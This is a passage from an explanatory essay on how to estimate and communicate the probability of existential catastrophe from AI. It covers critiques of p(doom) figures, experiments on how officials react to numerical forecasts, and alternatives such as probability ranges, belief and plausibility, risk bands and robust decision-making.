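Narayanan and Kapoor extend the warning to probabilities as large as 1 per cent. A 1 per cent chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive today comes to 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. They say that accepting this number would lead governments to increase spending by orders of magnitude and consider drastic measures such as stopping AI development. But people routinely insure against risks of 1 per cent, and few would call a huge response irrational if astronomers measured a 1 per cent chance of a fatal impact,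 so this isn't Pascal's reasoning. The multiplication is sound, and the dispute is therefore about whether anyone has good reason to believe the 1 per cent estimate.

### Numbers that lose their caveats

Narayanan and Kapoor recount that Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling her view of AI techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. Her figure is higher than Ord's 1 in 10 and about 40 times the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100, but she gave no period or definition of doom, so nobody can properly compare them. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower than Khan's.

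Narayanan and Kapoor describe a cycle in which experts turn vague fears into numbers and policymakers turn the numbers back into vague fears, losing any reservations along the way. Most people have no training in handling very small or very large numbers, and sort them into categories such as "insignificantly small". Narayanan and Kapoor would rather "cut the charade of quantification". They strongly disagree with the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and gives no probability, but they praise its bluntness.

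Words lose information too, as when a 30 per cent chance of success at the Bay of Pigs reached Kennedy as "a fair chance". In a talk reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Philip Tetlock said that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent. He added that well-known experts have little reason to be clearer, because they already have high reputations, which they could lose by giving a number that turns out badly.

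### The case that published risks are too high

Several critics think that current estimates of extinction risk are too high as well as uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor give social reasons for this. They argue that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and then work among others who believe the same. In the AI safety community, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, a high p(doom) has also become a way to show commitment. Extinction forecasters can't correct such a bias by checking their record, whereas election forecasters who always favoured the incumbent would discover their mistake after a few elections.

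Other critics look at how each risk would work. One objection to Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is that an infection would have to kill more than 99.9999 per cent of people to leave fewer than about 7,000 alive. The Zaire strain of Ebola kills about 90 per cent of the people it infects, which would leave about 800 million survivors even if everyone on Earth caught it. Making a virus better at spreading may also make it less deadly. In a 2012 experiment, the virologist Ron Fouchier adapted H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, and none of the six ferrets that caught it this way died.

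To cause extinction, somebody would also have to want to kill everyone, develop and test the virus without being caught, and defeat every country's quarantines, drugs and vaccines. This is a good reason to put extinction from a pandemic well below 1 in 30. It is a weaker objection to Ord's actual figure, which includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and so does not require everyone to die. A long chain of steps can also make a risk look too small if one hidden factor, such as a great advance in biological design, would make several steps easier.

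For AI, most of the gap between Carlsmith's 5 per cent and David Thorstad's far lower figure comes from two of Carlsmith's six premises. These are that safe systems would be much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones, and that humanity would permanently lose control. Thorstad's answers to these two alone make his total 32,000 times lower, so they are the most useful premises to examine when judging whether Carlsmith's estimate is inflated.

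Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some biases push estimates down, but they find the arguments for these less persuasive. In any case, they leave them out of the essay because people who want governments to restrict freedom are citing high estimates and should have to defend them. That is a reasonable rule for a political debate, but looking only at the upward biases can't show that the figures are too high overall.

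### Reasons the public can examine

This rule about who must defend their numbers is part of a broader argument about legitimate government. People can ignore the odds published for a horse race, so the publisher need not explain them. But a government that restricts what people may do has to justify itself to those people, and Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom "based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A policymaker who relies on a forecast therefore needs the forecaster to give an explanation the public can examine.

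Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there are only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right. A forecaster can point to the frequency of similar past events, derive the number from a reliable theory, or ask for trust on the basis of a track record. They argue that all three fail for extinction from AI, which leaves only the forecaster's judgement. Their main example of a costly policy is a ban on releasing AI models openly, so that anyone can download and change them. The costs would fall mostly on the companies and people who benefit from open models, and the government would have to justify those costs to them by citing a speculative future danger.

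The argument applies only to public policy. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to academic forecasts of existential risk, and think companies and other private decision-makers may find them useful. They also accept forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects as a basis for less drastic policies, such as preparing for job losses. They ask forecasters to publish their methods and evidence, as the 2022 tournament did, and say policymakers should ignore surveys that just combine researchers' opinions.

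They advise governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do good on balance even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they consider them unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe advanced AI as a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They still argue that people and organisations will change more slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects on society. They want a broad set of defences, in which making AI systems safe is only one part. They see resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover, as the most neglected part and want to make it central.

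Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which many forecasts of sudden and dangerous progress assume. They plan to test this by giving AI agents long, open-ended research projects. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the leading agents' papers, and the team plans to repeat the test regularly with better models. The earlier essay called for this kind of evidence, which people who disagree about p(doom) can all examine by reading the papers and reviews.

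The demand for public reasons is most persuasive against a bare number, such as a survey median. It is less persuasive against an argument like Carlsmith's, which anyone can read and dispute premise by premise, even though the probabilities are his own. Governments also have to act on judgements that reasonable people reject, such as whether a hostile state will attack. And people who fear AI can use the same principle against companies that build dangerous systems, because those companies impose a risk on everyone without asking. Whether one accepts the argument depends largely on whether one thinks a government must justify itself only when it restricts people, or also when it lets some people endanger the rest.

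### The guess that remains without a number

Decision-makers still have to judge probabilities when their advisers don't state them. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, give the example of General Stanley McChrystal, who in 2009 recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan. He told President Obama that this offered "the best prospect for success", but did not explicitly say in his report how good that prospect was. The best available plan might raise the chance of success from 10 to 12 per cent or from 30 to 70 per cent, and perhaps only the larger increase would justify sending the soldiers. Obama had to guess how much the plan would improve the odds, and nobody else could examine his estimate because it was never stated.

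Narayanan and Kapoor make guesses of this kind too. If 15 per cent is a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, then a techno-optimist's estimate can be no higher than about 0.015 per cent. They may be right that restrictions would increase existential risk, but readers have no more past cases or settled theory to check this claim against than they have for Ord's 1 in 10.

A very low figure can be as falsely precise as a high one. Someone who sees a 1 per cent chance that the real risk from AI is 10 per cent must put the overall risk at 0.1 per cent or more. To put it at one in a million, they must give the 10 per cent view no more than one chance in 100,000 of being right. Few people can claim that much confidence in a disputed question about a technology that does not yet exist. A sceptic therefore needs strong reasons for a tiny number, as a worried person needs reasons for a large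 one. People still don't have to take every alarming claim seriously, because a stranger who announces an alien invasion without evidence may deserve less than one chance in 100,000.

Uncertainty by itself does not favour leaving AI development unrestricted. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that if forecasts are as unreliable as they say, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The reader accepted their test that a policy should help even if the risk is negligible, but proposed a second test, that it should also help if the risk is high. A programme to improve hospitals' readiness for epidemics might pass both. Doing nothing about AI easily passes the first but probably fails the second. A permanent ban on advanced AI probably fails the first, because it would give up the technology's benefits to avoid a negligible risk.

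### How numbers changed officials' choices

A common objection to numerical estimates is that they make guesses look scientific and so encourage leaders to take risks. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 407 national security officials, mostly American military officers around the rank of colonel, and about 3,000 members of the public recruited online.

In the first experiment, participants read about a proposed military action and rated their support for it on a seven-point scale. The main group of 208 officials considered a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. Half the participants, chosen at random, read the chances in words such as "likely", and the others read percentages such as 65 per cent. The researchers also varied the chances themselves. In the hostage case, the probability that the hostages were at the suspected site was 50, 65 or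 80 per cent. A second group of 199 officials saw only the middle version of the hostage case.

| Group | Change in support with numbers, all cases | Change in the middle hostage case |
|---|---|---|
| Main group of officials | −0.10 | −0.92 |
| Second group of officials | – | −0.81 |
| Members of the public | −0.45 | −0.98 |

Participants who saw percentages were no keener to act. If anything, they were more cautious and more willing to wait for further information. In the second group of officials, support for waiting rose from 3.1 to 4.1 points. In the main group, the overall fall in support for action could have been due to chance, and it was statistically significant in only one of the nine cases, the middle hostage case. The second group's strong result comes from that same case. The experiment is therefore good evidence that percentages don't make officials generally more enthusiastic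 about risky action, but weaker evidence that they make officials more careful.

In the second experiment, the main group of officials and half of the public participants made their own estimates on 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some gave percentages and others chose from seven phrases. The officials who gave percentages had error scores 14 per cent worse than those who used phrases, mostly because their answers were too close to 0 or 100. Their answers were on average 26 points away from 50 per cent, compared with 19 points for the others. The gap in error scores fell to between 6 and 8 per cent when the researchers interpreted the phrases differently, and it was too small to be significant among the more accurate half of participants.

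Friedman and colleagues suspect that training would correct most of this overconfidence. A later study of 1,894 national security officials, *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), supports this view. It found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

These results apply only loosely to existential risk. The military cases used probabilities such as 35 or 80 per cent, and none as small as 1 in 1,000. Both versions also told participants that the estimates were subjective and that the analysts had incomplete information, so the experiment did not test how people react to a figure like "1 in 6" when it is quoted without such caveats. It is also unclear what caution would mean for AI, since one cautious person might want to delay a new system and another a law against it.

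### Estimates in real decisions

There is less evidence about how leaders use such numbers in real decisions. The best-known case is the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011. According to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), the deputy director of the CIA put the chance that bin Laden was in the suspected house at 60 per cent, while other analysts said 40. Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation", and in other accounts he treated it as a coin flip. He approved the raid. The disagreement mattered only if he would have acted at 60 per cent but not at 40, and the public accounts don't show whether that was so.

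Some funders limit how much they rely on a single estimate. GiveWell, which recommends charities mainly in global health, calls cost-effectiveness the most important input to its evaluations. But in a statement that a commenter quotes under *The best cause will disappoint you*, it adds, "we do not assess programs solely based on their estimated cost-effectiveness". This gives some protection against the optimiser's curse, because an estimate that is too high by chance isn't enough to get a programme recommended. GiveWell also has randomised trials for many of the programmes it compares, whereas no one can run such a trial on extinction.

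Neither case involved an existential risk. Open Philanthropy paid for Carlsmith's report and for the superforecasters' answers to his questions, so at least one large funder wanted such numbers, but that doesn't show that the estimates changed any grants. Narayanan and Kapoor think people mostly use the figures to signal that some experts consider the danger serious. If they are right, the difference between 5 and 10 per cent has probably changed few budgets, and AI's place at the top of the list has had more influence.

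## Ways to state uncertainty without a single probability

A forecaster who can't choose between 0.1, 5 and 20 per cent can report that uncertainty instead of picking a number. There are several ways to do this, and some are more useful than others for making decisions.

### Ranges and sets of probabilities

The simplest way is to give a range, such as "between 0.1 and 20 per cent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a fuller version, in which a person's opinion is a whole set of probabilities. The set is like a committee whose members each have an exact probability for everything. The person firmly holds only the opinions that all members share.

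A set of probabilities can show how much evidence lies behind an opinion. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and a second coin, which may be biased, has never been tossed. Alexander would give heads a 50 per cent chance for both. Someone who uses sets can say 50 per cent for the first coin and anything from 0 to 100 per cent for the second.

Sets of probabilities can also explain a common pattern in how people bet. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others, each blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more likely. No single probability fits both choices, but a set does, because the chance of blue could be anything from zero to two-thirds and people may prefer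 bets whose odds they know. Some experiments have found this pattern less often than the early ones did.

It is harder to say how a person who holds a set of probabilities should choose between options. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* describes a rule called maximality, under which one option beats another only if it is better under every probability in the set. If neither option is better under all of them, the person may choose either.

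Suppose a safety programme would halve a risk, and its cost is as bad as one extra percentage point of risk. The programme is worth funding if the risk is above 2 per cent. If a government's range for the risk is 3 to 20 per cent, the programme is worth funding at every value in the range. If the range is 0.1 to 20 per cent, maximality permits either funding the programme or rejecting it. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave answers well above and well below 2 per cent, so a range that covered their views would also permit either choice.

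The best-known objection comes from Adam Elga. Suppose a person is offered two bets on the untested coin, one after the other. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Taking both gains her $5 however the coin lands. But if her range for heads is 0 to 100 per cent, each bet alone has an expected value anywhere from −$10 to $15, so maximality lets her refuse both and miss the guaranteed $5. A government could make the same mistake by separately rejecting two safety measures, one that helps if AI advances quickly and one that helps if it advances slowly.

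Elga first argued that no decision rule for sets of probabilities could forbid refusing both bets, but later acknowledged that one does. Critics of that rule say it leads to strange choices in other cases. Some defenders of sets accept that a reasonable person may refuse both bets.

Using a set of probabilities can also make it hard to learn from evidence. If a new finding is ten times likelier in a world where AI will cause a catastrophe, a person who started at 0.1 per cent should move to about 1 per cent, and one who started at 50 per cent should move to about 91 per cent. But no finding can move someone who started at exactly 0 or 100 per cent, so a range that covers everything from 0 to 100 stays that wide whatever the evidence. To learn anything, people have to rule out the extremes at the start, and they may have no evidence for where to set the limits.

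New information can even widen a range. Suppose you know nothing about a claim, so your range for it is 0 to 100 per cent. Somebody who knows whether it is true writes the correct answer, "true" or "false", on the heads side of a fair coin and the other word on the tails side, and hides which side is heads. You give heads a 50 per cent chance. The coin lands with "true" showing, so it has landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Your range for heads is now also 0 to 100 per cent. Seeing "false" would have had the same effect, so you knew before looking that you would lose your 50 per cent estimate. Defenders of ranges reply that each member of the imaginary committee has reasoned correctly, and that they disagree about heads only because they disagree about the claim.

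*Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, an article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, explains that people who use sets of probabilities generally behave like people who use single ones once both have plenty of evidence of the same kind. Forecasters of extinction have no such evidence. The philosopher Seamus Bradley, who defends sets as a description of belief, applied them to decisions about climate change. He called his conclusions "largely negative" because choosing under such severe uncertainty is difficult with any method.

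### Belief and Plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn's 2026 brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a different pair of numbers, belief and plausibility. They come from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics from the 1960s and 1970s. Belief is the share of the evidence that supports a claim. Plausibility is one minus the share that counts against it.

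Lohn explains the terms with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side and at most four have stars, so the Belief that the die will land on a star is 1/6 and the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 represents your ignorance about the three unseen sides. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

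Belief in a claim and Belief in its opposite need not add up to one. If a witness who is 80 per cent reliable accuses somebody of murder, the Belief in that person's guilt is 80 per cent. The other 20 per cent doesn't count towards Belief in their innocence, because an unreliable witness may still have named the right person.

Lohn writes these judgements as a triplet of support, counter-evidence and ignorance, which add up to one. The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He then shows that one probability can stand for very different triplets. An expert who gives a 0.25 chance of AI catastrophe might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0] if she knows everything relevant and three-quarters of it points to safety, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] if she knows almost nothing. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 25 per cent in the first case and 99.7 per cent in the second.

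Both triplets give 0.25 only because Lohn divides support by the sum of support and counter-evidence. He also says that ignorance works like a starting probability of 0.5, which suggests instead adding half of the ignorance to the support. The table compares the two methods. Its last two rows are triplets that Lohn suggests the sceptical and concerned forecasters might have had in mind.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability, ignoring ignorance | Probability, splitting ignorance evenly |
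|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% | 42% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| Sceptics: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50% | 0.1% | 25% |
| Concerned: [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 99.9% | 25% | 50% |

Lohn uses the last two rows to show that the groups could agree completely about the evidence for catastrophe and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of 250. If the groups split their ignorance evenly, the probabilities from the same triplets differ by only a factor of two.

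Neither conversion is clearly right. Ignoring ignorance assumes that the unknown evidence would divide the same way as the known evidence, which is a lot to infer from 0.4 per cent of the total. An even split gives a 50 per cent chance to any claim that nobody knows anything about, however far-fetched. Asking experts for the triplet is therefore safer than working it out from a probability, and Lohn recommends that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

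### Combining two experts

Evidence theory also has rules for combining opinions. Lohn imagines two experts with triplets of [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying their figures gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for agreement on safety. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, which comes from multiplying each expert's figure for catastrophe by the other's figure for safety and adding the results.

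Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], so Belief is 3 per cent and Plausibility is 32 per cent. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other figures by 0.71 so that they add up to one. This gives [0.042, 0.958, 0], so Belief and Plausibility are both 4.2 per cent.

Both rules give a lower Belief than either expert had, because they assume that the experts have independent evidence and most of it points to safety. If the experts had read the same papers, their agreement would add little. For that case, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging, which gives about 17 per cent here. If the experts had meant that they didn't know how to assign the remaining probability, with triplets of [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8], the combined Belief would be 32 per cent and the Plausibility 100 per cent. Two experts who say "15 per cent"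 and "20 per cent" can therefore produce a combined Belief anywhere from 3 to 32 per cent, depending on what they meant and where they got their evidence.

Lohn calls these varied and sometimes strange results an important shortcoming, and cites the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh on the paradoxes. In Zadeh's best-known example, one doctor is 99 per cent sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99 per cent sure of concussion. Each gives a brain tumour the remaining 1 per cent. Dempster's rule then gives the tumour a Belief of 100 per cent, because it is the only diagnosis that neither doctor has ruled out. This result depends largely on treating the doctors as infallible. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being unreliable, Belief in the tumour falls to about 1.5 per cent. Even so, a small change in the inputs can matter this much when experts disagree strongly, as they do about AI.

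Judea Pearl, another computer scientist and a frequent critic of the theory, warned that Belief and Plausibility cannot always be read as the lower and upper limits of a probability. The 4.2 per cent above, for example, is lower than both experts' figures. Pearl still praised the theory as a "rich language" for describing evidence, close to the way people talk.

Lohn also concedes that experts' judgements of the evidence may be no more accurate than their probabilities, and possibly less, since analysts have more practice with probabilities. He mainly wants to improve how people think and talk about risk, but Plausibility could mislead them. Any claim with no evidence against it is 100 per cent plausible, and a newspaper reader who saw "99.7 per cent plausible" would probably think catastrophe was nearly certain.

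### A probability with a statement of confidence

Another option is to give one number and separately describe how strong its basis is. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) argue that "confidence" in this sense covers three separate things: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people disagree, and how far new information could change the estimate.

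Two decisions by American presidents show why the last of these matters. In 2007 intelligence analysts were almost certain that a building in Syria was a nuclear reactor built for military use. But they had found no other parts of a weapons programme, and the director of the CIA told President Bush that he could report such a programme only with "low confidence". The reactor was years from producing material for a bomb, so there was time to learn more, and Bush decided not to attack. Analysts were less certain about where Osama bin Laden was, but by spring 2011 they had run out of ways to learn more, and he might have left at any time, so President Obama ordered the raid.

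Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials use these distinctions when somebody states them. They gave 223 national security professionals three imaginary cases, including a hostage rescue, and randomly varied the probability and each kind of confidence. Support for action depended on the probability, on how much the analysts disagreed, and on whether further investigation might change their view. The effect of the evidence's reliability narrowly missed statistical significance. The chance of learning more had its largest effect on willingness to wait, as it should. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online could also tell the three kinds of confidence apart when making forecasts.

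In an earlier article, Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range can always be condensed into a single number, and that a statement of confidence is most useful when it indicates how far that number might move. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* prefers this approach to sets of probabilities, at least as a first attempt.

A forecaster might put a risk at 5 per cent and add that two years of research have a 1 in 4 chance of raising her estimate to 14 per cent and a 3 in 4 chance of lowering it to 2. The two results average 5 per cent, as they must for her estimates to be consistent. A government considering a costly measure that is worthwhile only above 10 per cent would then know to pay for the research and decide later. Given only the 5 per cent estimate, it would reject the measure. A range of 2 to 14 per cent wouldn't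 show how likely the higher figure was. The extra numbers are also guesses, but people can check them in two years, unlike a forecast for 2100.

### Wide bands

Governments often sort risks into broad bands. In the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015), each step on the likelihood scale was ten times the one before. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) uses smaller steps, with five bands: below 0.2 per cent, 0.2 to 1, 1 to 5, 5 to 25, and above 25. The bands give the likelihood over the next two years for malicious threats and the next five for all other risks. The guide places a pandemic from an unknown pathogen in the 5 to 25 per cent band.

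Bands prevent people from giving too many digits, but they can still suggest too much certainty. An estimate of 1 per cent that could be wrong by a factor of ten either way spans four of the five British bands. To show such uncertainty, the UK government's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 register, gives each score a confidence rating and uses lines on the chart to show how far the risk might lie from its dot. Bands also work badly for a chain of steps. If three steps each have a chance of 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of all three is between 0.01 and 1.6 per cent.

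The British bands are too coarse at the bottom for most existential risks. If Ord's risks were constant over the century, his 1 in 10 for AI would come to about 0.5 per cent in five years, which is in the second-lowest band. Every other danger in his table would fall in the lowest band, so engineered pandemics and exploding stars would get the same rating. Adding lower bands, each a tenth of the one above, would separate them.

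AI itself is not on the chart, because the government treats it as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem like climate change, and assesses it separately. In February 2026 someone asked in Parliament whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk.

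### Policies that work across many models

An alternative to describing the uncertainty better is to look for a policy that doesn't depend on resolving it. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method for this called robust decision-making. They test each policy against many models of the future, find the conditions in which it fails badly, and try to redesign it so that it does acceptably in those conditions too.

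The table uses invented numbers to show how this works. Preparation removes 30 per cent of the risk, but its drawbacks are as bad as an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk. A ban removes 90 per cent, but its drawbacks are as bad as an extra 5 points. Each entry adds the drawbacks to the remaining risk, so lower is better.

| Policy | Risk is 0.01% | Risk is 1% | Risk is 10% | Risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
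| Do nothing | 0.01 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Preparation | 0.11 | 0.8 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Ban | 5.0 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

If analysts consider only the first three models, preparation is the most robust policy. It is never more than 1.1 points worse than the best option, while the ban can be 5 points worse and doing nothing 4 points worse. If they add the 20 per cent model, preparation can be 7.1 points worse, and the ban has the smallest maximum loss. Nobody has assigned a probability to any of the models, but somebody had to decide whether 20 per cent was plausible enough to include, which is very close to the judgement of probability that the method was meant to avoid.

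The usual solution is a policy that changes as people learn. A government could prepare now and impose a ban only if agreed warning signs showed that the risk was 10 per cent or more. With perfect warning signs, this policy would be within about 0.1 points of the best option in every column. Signs that appear early enough are hard to find, and McCaslin and colleagues were also looking for them with their conditional trees.

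The British government does something similar, though simpler, by planning for consequences that many emergencies share. It keeps stockpiles and expert response teams that would be useful in almost any disaster, though they would help much less in a catastrophe that was over before anyone could act.

### Yudkowsky's advice against invented numbers

Yudkowsky (2008), in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, argues that people should often leave the numbers out. He advises against turning a gut feeling into a figure by any method that isn't itself numerical. "Numbers should come from numbers," he writes. A person trying to catch a ball does better to trust her eyes and legs than to estimate probabilities for where it will land, and her intuition about risk may also work better if she doesn't convert it into a number.

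Yudkowsky's example is a talk about the Large Hadron Collider. The speaker gave at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the safety papers were flawed and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if they were, the same figures as in Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's example. Yudkowsky accepts that the papers might be wrong, but objects that the numbers make shaky reasoning look authoritative. They also make it seem that another physics paper could change the conclusion, when the speaker could have made the same argument against any paper. Yudkowsky would rather debate the general rule of banning experiments whenever the proof of safety might contain a mistake, because people would then think of past cases and of everything else the rule would forbid.

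The 2026 forum post *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* judges 11 claims about AI, arrives at 42.22 per cent, and then lowers this to 17.42 per cent to allow for other considerations. The final figure had risen since the previous year, mostly because the blogger decided that the old method for this adjustment was "completely wrong" and had cut the estimate by more than a factor of ten. When a change of method can move an estimate that far, the digits after the decimal point mean nothing.

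Yudkowsky's advice has exceptions. He thinks almost any real numerical basis is better than a vague feeling, and that writing down probabilities can expose contradictions, such as one in his own estimates. A device with a one in a million chance of destroying the world would alarm him more than the collider did, yet he doubts he could make a million statements as secure as "the collider is safe" and be wrong only once. He leaves the contradiction alone because changing one number to fit the other wouldn't make either more accurate.

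### The choice that remains

Bayesians reply that people still have to choose, whether or not they state a number. *The Bayesian Mindset*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, summarises a group of theorems behind this reply, which say that a person's decisions either fit some set of probabilities and values or are inconsistent, self-defeating or odd in some other way. To be consistent, people only need to act as if they had these probabilities, not write them down. Yudkowsky accepts this, but thinks that people can't calculate well enough to be fully consistent and should care more about being accurate.

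If a programme is worth funding only when the risk is above 2 per cent, a government that funds it acts as if the risk is above that threshold, and one that refuses acts as if the risk is lower. A government that calls the risk unknowable, or gives a range of 0.1 to 20 per cent, still has to choose, because postponing the decision means going without the programme for now.

The philosopher James Joyce objects that a forced choice may not reveal what a person thinks. Being unable to compare two options is different from thinking they are equal. Adding a dollar to one option would settle the choice for someone who thinks they are equal, but it might not for someone who can't compare them. A Bayesian can accept this as a description of the official's state of mind and still ask whether her choices are consistent. If she funds this programme but refuses an equally effective and cheaper one against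 the same risk, no probability can justify both decisions.

Acting consistently requires much less than an exact forecast. An official who puts the risk at 5 per cent and one who puts it at 50 per cent should both fund the programme, so they need only agree that the risk is above 2 per cent. But being consistent doesn't show that they are right about this, since someone could be perfectly consistent while always acting as if the risk were one in a million, or always as if it were 90 per cent.
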